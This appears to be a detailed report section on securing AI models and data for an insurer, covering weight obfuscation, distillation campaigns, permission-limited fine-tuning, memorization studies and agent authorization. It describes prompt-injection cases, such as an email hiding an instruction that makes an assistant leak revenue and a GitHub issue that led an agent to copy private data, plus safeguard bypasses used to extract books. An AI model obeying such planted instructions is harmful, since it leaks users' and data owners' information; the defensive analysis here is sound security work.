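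The owner multiplies some of the weights by a secret number and corrects the result at a later step. If the number is 0.2, the later step has to multiply the affected values by 5. The scheme splits this correction into two factors, such as 0.25 and 20, and includes only the 0.25 in the distributed model. The 20 is in an encrypted file that each authorized user opens with a personal key. Without the 20, the values stay wrong and the model's answers are useless. The scheme also renames the model's operations and adds fake connections to make its structure harder to understand.

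Song and colleagues tested this on six small image models using CIFAR-100. With the right key, average accuracy barely changed, from 71.39% to 71.38%. The average time for a test run rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds. Almost all of the added time came from disguising the model, since the key added only about 1 millisecond.

The disguise gave partial protection. An analysis tool still extracted 48.9% of the weights from the running model, compared with 51.6% and 97.76% for two earlier methods. The key had no effect on this figure, but it did help when the researchers bypassed the user credential check, because the model then gave invalid answers.

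The researchers also played the part of an attacker who tries to guess the missing factors. This attacker had 100 labelled pictures and could test up to 2,000 guesses. Success meant restoring at least 90% of the original accuracy:

| Number of missing factors | Successful attempts | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (systematic search) | 3 of 3 | 71.1% |
| 10 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
| 22 | 1 of 3 | 63.9% |
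| 44 | 0 of 3 | 52.6% |
| 88 | 0 of 3 | 7.2% |
| 352 | 0 of 3 | 1.9% |

The results favour using many factors, but they come from only three attempts per setting. A thief with a copy on their own computer can also make far more than 2,000 guesses.

The scheme has a more serious weakness that this search didn't test. Even with 352 factors, all the values at one correction step need the same total correction, and the tested models have only ten such steps. Where the correction is in a layer of its own, a thief who can edit the program could replace both factors with a single number. The thief would then need to find ten numbers instead of 352, and the researchers' own search found ten in every attempt. This attack falls within the paper's threat model, which accepts that attackers may tamper with software on their own devices.

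The scheme also assumes that authorized users won't share their keys. All users receive the same factors, encrypted separately for each person, so one user who extracts them can unlock the model for everyone. Song and colleagues leave revocation to future work, so a customer whose contract has ended can keep using the model.

Neither method has been tested on a model anywhere near a trillion parameters. They can make a stolen copy less convenient to use, but neither should be a reason for the insurer to relax control over who gets a copy.

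### Distillation

Distillation gets around all these measures, because a competitor can train a model on another model's answers using only permitted queries, without access to the weights. Companies also use distillation legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model.

Even a strict bandwidth limit doesn't help much. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese AI companies had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer had 1,000 tokens of four bytes, the answers would total 64 gigabytes. They could pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about six days, and they would look like normal traffic.

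The 16 million exchanges average about 667 per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily reach. RAND recommends limiting the number of queries per credential at SL3. Such limits make copying harder, but they are weak against someone who can open thousands of accounts.

#### The September 2026 advisory

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal warning about distillation in September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

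According to the advisory, the companies gained access through the developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms that resell the models, and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service and can hide who is sending requests. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Proxy services known as "transfer stations" helped them avoid geographic restrictions. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another.

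Some details in the advisory should be treated with caution. It dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and says the campaign supplied training data for the R1 and V3 models. But the list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period and well after R1's release in early 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it wouldn't require unauthorized access. These problems don't refute the general finding, which fits what American developers have reported, but they make the lists a poor basis for judging how much distillation contributed to any one model.

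A White House memorandum from April 2026 acknowledged that distilled models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). It also warned that the copies can be cheaper and may lack the original's safety protections. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, whereas a competitor who distills it gets only part of its ability, and how much depends on the number and quality of the answers collected.

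#### Who can notice the pattern

Detecting distillation means looking at many requests together, and no company in the chain necessarily has all of them:

| Company | What it can usually observe | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator | Its users' accounts, payments and queries | The same users' activity on other services |
| Platform provider | Each tenant's account and volume of queries | The people behind an aggregator's account, and activity on other platforms |
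| Model provider | Queries through its own interface, and whatever its resellers report | Individual customers of those resellers |

When a cloud platform resells a model, the platform provider is best placed to notice a suspicious tenant. It knows who pays, how quickly a new account reaches its maximum use and whether several accounts behave alike. But it earns money from every query, so it has less reason to investigate than the model provider, whose product is at risk. The model provider's contract should therefore require the platform to monitor for distillation, report suspicious accounts and suspend them when the evidence is strong.

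The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare their findings, since a campaign may look ordinary on each service alone. This creates a privacy problem for customers such as the insurer, whose queries contain policyholders' claims. The companies could start by sharing the payment details, network addresses and usage patterns of suspicious accounts, but not the text of their queries. They would miss some campaigns, but they wouldn't spread medical and financial records to more companies.

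Confidential computing can also make detection harder. A protected area that hides queries from the platform's staff also hides them from the platform's monitoring software. The approved program would have to look for suspicious patterns itself and report only a warning. Its developers would need to add this function before the model provider approves the measurement.

The agencies also advise developers to subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. This could harm honest customers. If the insurer opened a new account and immediately submitted 100,000 old claims for scoring, its use would resemble a distillation campaign. Lawfare reports that Google has described an attack on its Gemini model involving the same number of queries. The platform might then give the insurer slightly worse answers without telling it, and claims staff would act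 on them. The insurer should tell the platform about large jobs in advance, and its contract should require the platform to suspend service openly instead of secretly lowering answer quality.

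## Restricting access to training data and to models trained on it

A model's answers can also reveal the text it learned from. A file's access control list, which names who may use the file and how, protects it only where it is stored. Once the fine-tuning job has read a claims file, the contents influence the model's weights, which carry no list of permitted readers. A user who can query the model may then learn what the file says without having permission to read it.

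The original permissions can be lost even before training. When the insurer copies claims from its branches into the training bucket, a single bucket policy replaces thousands of separate access lists. That policy gives access to the fine-tuning job and a few approved data scientists, but it doesn't record that only the northern branch may read claim 4471. The insurer has to save each file's original access list when it makes the copy, because it can't recover the list from the model.

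*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that fine-tunes a model on internal files, including pay policies that only human resources staff may read. If an employee in another department has access to the model and asks about pay, it may quote or paraphrase the policies, even if the employee isn't trying to find out anything confidential. Software that looks for copied sentences would miss the paraphrase.

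### A rule for fine-tuned models

Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose that a company provide a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every sensitive document used to fine-tune it. If D is the set of those documents and A(d) is the set of people who may read document d, the permitted users are the people who appear in every A(d):

U(D) = ⋂ A(d), for all d in D

Suppose the insurer has a claims handbook that Alice, Bob and Charlie may read, a fraud guide open to Alice and Charlie, and an investigation report open to Alice alone. The rule gives these results:

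| Documents used for fine-tuning | Who may use the model |
|---|---|
| Handbook | Alice, Bob, Charlie |
| Fraud guide | Alice, Charlie |
| Report | Alice |
| Handbook and fraud guide | Alice, Charlie |
| Handbook and report | Alice |
| Fraud guide and report | Alice |
| All three | Alice |

Adding a document to the training data can only reduce the number of people allowed to use the model. If the insurer wants one model that all three people can use, it can train that model only on the handbook.

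The rule's protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so a model trained on the handbook can't reveal the report, however Bob words his questions. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning documents, so the base model must contain no private data. The access lists must also be correct. If a nested group gives an analyst access to a document by mistake, the rule can also let the analyst use a model trained on it.

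#### Choosing the documents and the users

When an administrator names the intended users, the software selects every document that all of them are allowed to read. This takes one pass through the access lists.

When the administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues look for the combination of documents and users that gives the largest product when the number of documents is multiplied by the number of users. In the example, the handbook alone scores 1 × 3 = 3, the handbook and fraud guide score 2 × 2 = 4, and all three documents score 3 × 1 = 3. The software would therefore train on the handbook and the fraud guide, for Alice and Charlie.

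Finding the best combination among many thousands of documents takes too much computation, so the software uses a shortcut. For each distinct access list, it collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. Finally, it discards combinations with too few documents or users and picks the remaining one with the highest score.

The shortcut works well when a few access lists govern most documents, but it can miss the best answer. Suppose the insurer has three branches, each with 20 claims handlers and 1,000 claims. Only a branch's handlers and 12 fraud investigators may read its claims, while everyone may read the insurer's 100 guidance documents.

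| Users of the model | Number of users | Usable documents | Share of all documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 72 | 100 | 3% | 7,200 |
| One branch and the investigators | 32 | 1,100 | 35% | 35,200 |
| Investigators only | 12 | 3,100 | 100% | 37,200 |

The investigators' model has the highest score, but the shortcut misses it because no document has an access list made up of the investigators alone. The shortcut picks a model for one branch instead. If the administrator names the investigators, the software immediately finds all 3,100 documents. The insurer should therefore decide who needs the model before running the software. The score also does not reflect whether a document is useful for the task, although Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a later version could give some documents or users more weight.

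In this invented example, the rule would exclude 97% of the documents, including every claim, from the training data for a model that the whole staff could use. Bhatt and colleagues describe this trade-off but don't measure it in a real company, where the amount of data excluded would depend on how finely the company divides access.

#### Microsoft's Copilot Tuning

Microsoft built the rule into Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own documents. The software leaves out any file that the model's intended user groups can't read, and Microsoft says the software also suggests other groups that would allow more files into the training set. The product launched in May 2025 for selected customers with at least 5,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning* (Chandra, 2025) lists the consultancy Ernst & Young and a Canadian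 law firm among the pilot customers.

The product applies the permissions that exist on the day of training. It copies the selected files into a snapshot, and neither the snapshot nor the model changes when someone later edits a file or loses access to it. According to Microsoft's administrator guide, data loss and retention policies that cover the original files don't cover the snapshot. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's FAQ, where the answer to whether governance policies persist through training is "Yes." The guide is more specific and safer to follow. The FAQ's advice to treat each model as a copy of its training data is still good.

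Two other details matter to anyone relying on the product:

- The owner of a tuned assistant can share it with new people at any time. The guide doesn't explain whether the software then checks those people against the training files. A customer can find out by sharing an assistant with a test account that lacks access to one of them.
- The guide contradicts itself about switching tuning off. One passage says this also stops people from using tuned assistants, but others say existing ones keep working. An administrator who discovers a leak should block or delete the assistant itself. Deleting it also removes the model and the snapshot.

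Retraining may not be available when a customer needs it. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reproduces a Microsoft notice that tuning would pause by August 20, 2026, with a preview of its replacement from September and a general release from December. Existing models kept running during the pause, but a customer who needed to remove a newly restricted document from a model could only delete the model or limit who used it.

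### Filtering documents at retrieval

The insurer can avoid much of this problem by keeping documents out of the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages when someone asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. FINOS describes several ways to preserve permissions in such a system. A typical one works like this:

1. The software splits each document into passages and stores them in an index. It tags each passage with the groups that may read it.
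2. Dana asks a question, and the software looks up which groups she belongs to.
3. The software searches only the passages that those groups may read.
4. The model receives the best matches and writes an answer.

The search software enforces access limits before the model receives any text. FINOS strongly discourages giving the model everything and instructing it to withhold some of it, because users can get the model to ignore such instructions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) also warns that models may appear to respect access limits but fail when the policy has detailed conditions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the model's internal activity to match the user's permissions. This doesn't require retraining, but it still relies on the model to withhold restricted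 information.

With filtered retrieval, the insurer can use all 3,100 documents in the example, and each person gets answers only from the documents they are allowed to see. The insurer can also withdraw a document by deleting its passages. However, the model receives only a few passages per question, so retrieval suits questions about what particular documents say. It can't replace training for a fraud detector, which has to learn patterns from thousands of claims.

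#### Stale permissions

The tags in the index are copies of the original permissions. If Dana moves to another branch on Monday and the index does not update its tags until Sunday, she can read northern claims through the assistant for six more days, although the storage service already blocks her requests. The software could instead check the original permissions each time before using a passage. This slows answers but is worthwhile for injury records.

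The same problem can affect AI tools that connect to another company's storage. Microsoft warns that such connections to SharePoint, its document storage service, can bypass a customer's policies, and recommends that access decisions reflect permission changes promptly. Microsoft has an interest in making this claim because it sells a competing assistant, but a customer can test it by removing someone's access to a file and then having that person ask the tool about the file.

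#### Shared indexes

If all the branches share one index, the search program can read every claim, and a single missing filter exposes them all, which is the confused deputy problem again. Separate indexes limit the damage because the program that serves the northern branch needs no permission to read southern claims.

FINOS cautions that a large company could end up with too many indexes to manage, and suggests merging detailed access levels into broader ones. A merged index is safe only if everyone who can search it is allowed to read everything in it. If one page of a claims file is restricted to medical assessors, any passage that includes part of that page needs the stricter tag.

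#### Cached answers

An application may save answers and reuse them to reduce costs. Suppose Alice asks which repair shops the insurer is investigating, and the answer comes from the report that only she may read. If Charlie later asks the same question, the application returns the saved answer without searching the index, so the filter does not run.

An application that caches answers can avoid showing them to people who lack access to the source documents by saving a list of those documents with each answer and checking the next person's permissions against it. Keeping a separate cache for each person also stops people from seeing each other's answers, but it saves less money. Even then, a person may get an old answer after losing access to a source document, so the application still has to recheck their permissions.

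#### Conversations with several participants

An assistant that respects Alice's permissions can still leak her documents to someone else. Bhatt and colleagues demonstrate this with an email assistant:

1. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. The email contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and propose a date with that number.
2. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply.
3. The assistant searches her mailbox, which she may read, and finds that the revenue is $7 million.
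4. The draft proposes meeting on May 7. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it.

Bhatt and colleagues don't report how often the attack succeeds. It gives Bob only a little information per email, but it gets past a human reviewer and would probably get past a filter looking for financial figures.

The proposed remedy is to use only documents that every participant may read. When Alice's assistant writes a reply to Bob, it can use documents open to both of them. It must ask Alice for permission to use any other document, or leave that document out if it sends emails without her review. If Bob works for another company, the assistant may also have to switch from a fine-tuned model to a general one, because he is unlikely to have access to all the fine-tuning data.

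This rule, applied strictly, prevents the assistant from checking Alice's calendar to answer a genuine question about when she is free, because Bob can't read the calendar. The assistant would have to ask for her approval often, and she might start approving requests without reading them. Each request should name the document and the recipient, because Alice can't tell from the finished draft what it reveals.

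When somebody joins a group conversation, the application should run another access check, because earlier answers may draw on documents that the newcomer can't read. It should hide those answers or start a new conversation.

### How much training text models reveal

The strict rule can make most of a company's documents unusable for a shared model, so its value depends on how easily people can extract training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

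| Model | Share of the book recovered | Had to bypass safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank them. It also shows an unusually successful case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, most of which another model was known to have memorized, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. Newer models have replaced these four, but the study shows that safeguards on a commercial service may not stop a model from reproducing memorized text.

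Fine-tuning can make a model output memorized text that it normally would not. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that weren't in the fine-tuning data, from prompts that contained none of the books' text. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make models reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. A model that passes a leak test may therefore fail it after more training. The insurer should treat permission to fine-tune its fraud model further as permission to read the claims.

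A model can reproduce a passage without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compares how often models reproduce training text and similar text that wasn't in their training data. Capable models reproduced both at about the same rate, because they were copying text already in the prompt. The paper recommends using text from outside the training data to set a threshold for claims of memorization. This objection hardly applies to Liu and Mireshghallah's findings, because their prompts contained no book text to copy.

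#### Evidence from fine-tuned models

Famous books are a poor guide to claims files, because a popular novel may appear in the training data many times and a claim only once. Studies of fine-tuned models are closer to the insurer's case. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites an attack on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that stores its results in a small add-on to the model. Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would pick out the training record about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This could reveal that someone made a claim, but not what the claim said.

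Other attacks try to recover the training data itself. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li (2025) compared a fine-tuned model with the general model it came from and recovered more of the fine-tuning data than earlier methods did. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA leaked less than other kinds of fine-tuning. This is consistent with the 77% figure, because a model can reproduce little of its training text and still show signs of which records it learned from.

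An average leak rate can hide the most serious leaks. If a model reveals one insurance claim in 10,000, the leak rate is only 0.01%, but that policyholder's injuries are no longer private. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) therefore recommends looking for the texts a model is most likely to have memorized.

The insurer can run such a test itself by adapting the design of *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025). That study fine-tuned two small models on emails, varying how often particular phone numbers appeared, then gave them the text before each number and checked whether they produced the right digits. The insurer could put one group of invented phone numbers in some of its training files and leave a second group out. If the model completes numbers from the first group more often, it has memorized them.

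### Training with differential privacy

The main alternative to restricting the model's users is to limit what the model can learn from any one record. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise during training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training method, and S any set of models that training could produce. In its simplest form, the guarantee is:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

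A smaller ε (epsilon) gives the record less influence and more privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana's neighbour has a claim in the training data. With ε = 1, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most 73%. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, which guarantees almost no privacy, although real attackers may learn much less than the limit allows.

Bhatt and colleagues object that useful models often need a large ε. They also point out that the guarantee weakens when a secret appears in many records, because ε becomes kε for a group of k records. If 100 memos describe a confidential project and ε is 0.1 for each memo, ε is 10 for the group, and the factor e^ε rises from about 1.1 to about 22,000. Adding enough noise to hide the whole project would make the model useless.

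This argument against relying on differential privacy is strong for business secrets but weaker for claims files, where the main concern is one person's injuries or finances. The insurer should apply the guarantee to each policyholder and all their claims together, because one person may appear in several files. The model could still learn what a typical whiplash claim looks like, which it needs to spot unusual ones.

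Other methods offer less assurance. Removing names and duplicate files reduces the risk, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* reports that attackers can often work out removed details from the surrounding text. Output filters can detect an account number, but they can't determine whether an answer comes from a file the user isn't allowed to read.

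The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to match privacy technologies to the level of risk. It gives differential privacy as an example for moderate risk. For high risk, it suggests federated learning, which trains on data at several sites without collecting it in one place, and methods of computing on encrypted or divided data. These methods protect the records from other companies during training, but someone who queries the finished model may still extract the records. Differential privacy is more useful for the insurer's problem than the technologies suggested for high risk.

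### When to apply the strict rule

The strict rule is a sensible default for a text-generating model trained on files with different permitted readers. The evidence doesn't show that a typical claims file will leak, but a company can't safely assume that it won't, because further training or a new attack can expose text that earlier tests missed.

Retrieval also lets the insurer follow the rule with less loss of usefulness. For a model that drafts customer letters, the insurer could fine-tune on the 100 guidance documents that everyone may read, then retrieve the relevant claim only for handlers who have permission to see it. Leaving claims out of the training data would do little harm, because a letter usually concerns one claim.

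The fraud model is a better candidate for an exception. It needs claims from all three branches, so the strict rule would prevent Dana from using it. She needs only a score, which gives her far fewer ways to extract an injury record than if she could ask questions and read the answers. The insurer could reasonably let her use the model if the application returns only the score and the training method limits each policyholder's influence on the model.

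Direct access to the model should still follow the strict rule. Under the insurer's permission table, the release reviewer has no access to the training data, so the reviewer should either test the model through the same restricted interface as Dana or get permission to read the claims.

### Approval by data owners and customers

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's need-to-know control, the owner of the data has the authority to grant exceptions. The owner can approve access for people who can't read the underlying files, which the rule from Bhatt and colleagues doesn't allow. For example, the head of claims could give Dana access to fraud scores without letting her read the southern claims.

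This flexibility helps only if owners understand what they are approving. A request to "use the fraud model" should specify whether the person will receive scores or free text, and include the results of any leak tests. If the training data has several owners, the insurer should require approval from each of them, because otherwise one department could give away another's data.

Customers also need a say when a provider's staff want to read their training data. The Cloud Security Alliance sets out a process for high-risk access of this kind:

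1. The provider lists its high-risk roles and the customer's approver for each.
2. An engineer requests access, and the provider tells the customer what it is for and which permissions it includes.
3. The customer approves the request and receives a notification when the engineer starts using the access.
4. The access expires after a set time, and the customer can see a log of the whole process.

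The first step is weak because each provider's own risk assessment determines which roles count as high-risk. A provider that considers its support engineers low-risk may never ask for approval. The insurer's contract should list the actions that always need approval, including reading claims files and changing the training set. It should also provide for an approver on nights and weekends, or engineers will press for a way around the process the first time a training run fails overnight.

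Copilot Tuning shows that such approval is practical in a commercial product. By default, Microsoft's staff cannot access a customer's tuning data. They can get access for support only after the customer approves the request through a system called Customer Lockbox.

### Tracking which data went into which model

The insurer can make these decisions only if it knows what data each model was trained on. Data lineage is a record of where data came from, how it changed and where it went. The Cloud Security Alliance tells companies to link every version of a dataset to the resulting model version and its training settings, and to classify models according to the information they were trained on. A model trained on medical records should therefore get the same classification as the records.

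For each model, the insurer should keep:

- the version of the training set, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each file
- the owner and original access list of each file
- the general model and any earlier fine-tuned model it came from
- the owners' approvals and the people who may use the model

Suppose a court case leads the insurer to restrict claim 4471 to its lawyers. The storage service can enforce the new permission at once, but the fraud model has already been trained on the file. If the insurer has lineage records, it can find every model trained on the claim and decide whether to retrain each one, limit its users or accept the risk. Otherwise, the insurer has to assume that any of its models might contain information from the claim.

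The records must also cover models derived from the original. If the insurer trains a smaller model on the fraud model's answers, the new training set contains no claims files, but the answers may still carry information from them. Newer training methods make this harder. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes an approach that learns not only from a company's data but also from its processes and conventions, which may have no access list to copy.

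Lineage records can't show which file led to a particular answer, since training mixes the influence of all the files. The records also need their own access controls, because a list of the files used in a fraud investigation could reveal whom the insurer suspects.

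## Limiting what AI agents may do on a user's behalf

The insurer's fraud model only returns a score, and a person decides what to do about it. An AI agent is a model that can also call tools by itself, for example to search files, send email or make payments. The software around the model gives it the user's request and a list of tools. The model chooses a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and this repeats until the model answers.

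A service has more to check when a request comes from an AI agent. The agent acts for a user but often has its own credentials, so two sets of permissions could apply. Prompt injection can also manipulate the agent. For example, an outsider who emails an insurer an invoice containing a hidden instruction may get the insurer's agent to misuse valid credentials.

The insurer can't rely on the model to refuse such instructions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models against carefully crafted ones. On average, 91% of the attacks succeeded against agents that chose one step at a time, and 79% against agents that wrote a plan first. Some recent models resist standard attacks far better, but the insurer still needs an enforcement point outside the model to block the attacks that get through.

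### Whose permissions the agent uses

Suppose Erin works in the insurer's payroll office. She may read payroll data but not send email from the company's official mailbox. An office agent may send email from that mailbox but not read payroll data. Erin asks the agent to email the June pay summary to the company's outside accountant.

| Permissions that apply | Read the summary | Send the email |
|---|---|---|
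| Erin's | Allowed | Refused |
| The agent's own | Refused | Allowed |
| Only what both are allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Whatever either is allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

If the agent uses Erin's permissions, it can do everything she can, but nothing more. That may include changing an employee's bank details, which a pay summary doesn't require. The services' logs may also show Erin's name beside actions she didn't choose.

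If the agent uses only its own permissions, the payroll service refuses the request. An administrator may then give the agent access to payroll data so that the request succeeds. Anyone who can use the agent may then be able to get payroll data through it, which makes it a confused deputy. Having an agent use its own permissions suits jobs that run without a user, such as a nightly report, as long as the insurer restricts who can change the job and read the result.

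The safest arrangement allows only what both Erin and the agent may do, and here it blocks the whole request. For the request to work, the insurer would have to let Erin use the mailbox and let the agent read the summary. Someone would then have to decide deliberately that payroll data may leave the company this way.

The arrangement in the last row of the table is usually a mistake. A developer can easily build an agent that reads payroll data with Erin's token and sends email with the agent's own credential. Each service correctly accepts the credential it receives, but Erin can now send payroll data from a mailbox she isn't allowed to use. To prevent this, an enforcement point has to check both the user's identity and the agent's at every step.

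Even that check doesn't cover the purpose of a request. If Erin and the agent each have both permissions, a hidden instruction could still make the agent send the summary to a stranger, so the insurer also has to restrict details such as the recipient.

### The Matrix's control on agents' tools

The "Agent Access Restriction" control in the AI Controls Matrix (IAM-18 in version 1.1) requires companies to limit an agent to the tools that its current activity needs. The Cloud Security Alliance says a company should list its agents' tools, rate each one by what it can do and how sensitive its data is, and identify an owner.

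The guidance then tells companies to authorize the agent "and/or" the user. Taken literally, this allows any of the three intended arrangements. The advice to platform and application providers is stricter and tells them to let customers restrict tools by both the agent and the requesting user. The need-to-know control adds that an agent's access to information should derive from the user's credential. These passages favour checking both identities, but a supplier could satisfy the looser wording by checking only one, so the insurer should require both checks in its contract.

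The Matrix also calls for each agent to have its own identity, so that logs show which agent acted. Agents should get passwords and keys from a secure store only when a tool needs them. Companies should document and audit agents' privileged access as they do for staff.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client, which is part of the application that runs the agent, calls them. A separate authorization server issues access tokens. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated July 28, 2026, sets out the process for tools that the client reaches over the web:

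1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it, points to a document about how to get access, and may list the scopes (permissions) that the request needs.
2. The client reads the document to find the right authorization server and records that server's identity.
3. The client identifies itself, either with an ID it already has or with a web address where the authorization server can read a description of it. The standard keeps an older registration method for compatibility.
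4. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the scopes and the MCP server that the token is for.
5. The user approves the request, and the authorization server returns a temporary code through the browser. If the reply names its issuer, the client checks the name against its record.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also sends a secret value that proves it started the process, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it alone.
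7. The client includes the token in every request. The MCP server must check that the token is valid and meant for that server.
8. If a later action needs more permission, the server refuses it and lists the missing scopes. The client can then ask for a broader token, a process called step-up authorization.

An MCP server must not accept tokens meant for other services or pass on the tokens it receives, so the payroll tool needs a separate credential to query a database. If that credential can read every pay record, only the tool's check on Erin protects the records she isn't allowed to see.

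Step-up authorization lets an agent start with few permissions, but they accumulate because the client requests new scopes together with the earlier ones to avoid losing access it still needs. An agent given access to payroll data for a summary might therefore still be able to read that data hours after finishing the summary. To maintain least privilege for each task, an application has to start again with a new, narrower token.

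The July version mostly clarified existing rules. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements, including the issuer check in step 5 and a rule against using one authorization server's credentials at another. Tabata notes that all six apply established practices from ordinary web logins.

#### What the protocol leaves to the application

Authorization is optional in MCP. Tools that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the client should take their credentials from the computer's settings instead of using MCP's authorization process. For web-based tools, the standard doesn't specify how the authorization server decides what to grant, so a token could give the agent all of Erin's permissions or only those the agent also has. A client can also act on its own behalf, without a user.

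The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user any data before sending it, and log tool use. These are recommendations, so an application can follow the standard without asking the user anything. Clients must treat a description of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, because a malicious server could describe a harmful tool as harmless.

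A valid token also doesn't show whether the user or an attacker's text caused the request. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an attack on an agent connected to GitHub through MCP. In a public report about a software project, the agent found an instruction to copy data from private projects into a public one. It obeyed, and the token check alone couldn't have stopped it because the token worked for every project. A token limited to the public project would have.

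### Who is accountable as autonomy grows

CoSAI assigns accountability for an agent's behaviour according to how independently the agent works. It adds a role, the "agentic provider", for the company that supplies the software agents run on. In the insurer's service, this could be the platform provider.

| Level | What the person does | Example | Mainly accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries out every action | Search | User or customer |
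| 1 | Starts each action | Code completion | User or customer |
| 2 | Approves the agent's plan | Drafting documents | Application provider |
| 3 | Supervises while it works within limits | Automated testing | Application provider |
| 4 | Handles exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application and agentic providers |
| 5 | Reviews the work afterwards | Research agents | Application and agentic providers |

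At level 2, accountability moves to the application provider even though a person still approves the plan. This is reasonable because the application provider decides how often the user must approve something and what each approval request shows. At levels 4 and 5, CoSAI makes two companies accountable together, which departs from its principle of a single accountable party. The insurer could avoid the overlap by holding the agentic provider accountable for whether the limits work and the application provider accountable for setting them correctly.

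CoSAI also divides the work of controlling tools. The application provider builds the access limits, the agentic provider supplies the permission system, and the platform provider secures the connections and limits how often agents can use them. The customer sets the business rules, monitors tool use and remains accountable for defining how far an agent may act alone.

People must also be able to intervene immediately when any autonomous agent is running. CoSAI's example procedure gives staff about ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation. An agent can send an email faster than that, so a stop button limits repeated harm but may come too late to prevent a single irreversible action.

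### Enforcing permissions outside the model

Researchers often test such limits with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in settings such as banking and office work. It hides an attacker's instructions in the data that an agent's tools return, then records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, compared three systems that control an agent's actions from outside the model:

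- Progent, from 2025, has a model write rules for the task about which tools the agent may call and with what details.
- CaMeL, also from 2025, turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any untrusted text, and restricts where data can go.
- KAIROS runs the agent in a sealed environment and checks the files it changes and the requests it sends. It allows actions based on trusted information and holds the doubtful ones while the agent continues. A second model then compares each held action with the user's task and releases or refuses it.

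The results with GPT-4.1 as the agent were:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

When Hempel and colleagues made KAIROS refuse every doubtful action, about as many attacks succeeded as before, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks when it was not under attack. The fixed rules therefore provided most of the security, and the second model restored the agent's usefulness. The researchers ran each configuration once, so small differences in the table mean little. They also connected KAIROS to the benchmark's simulated tools, which label each action more clearly than real file and network traffic does.

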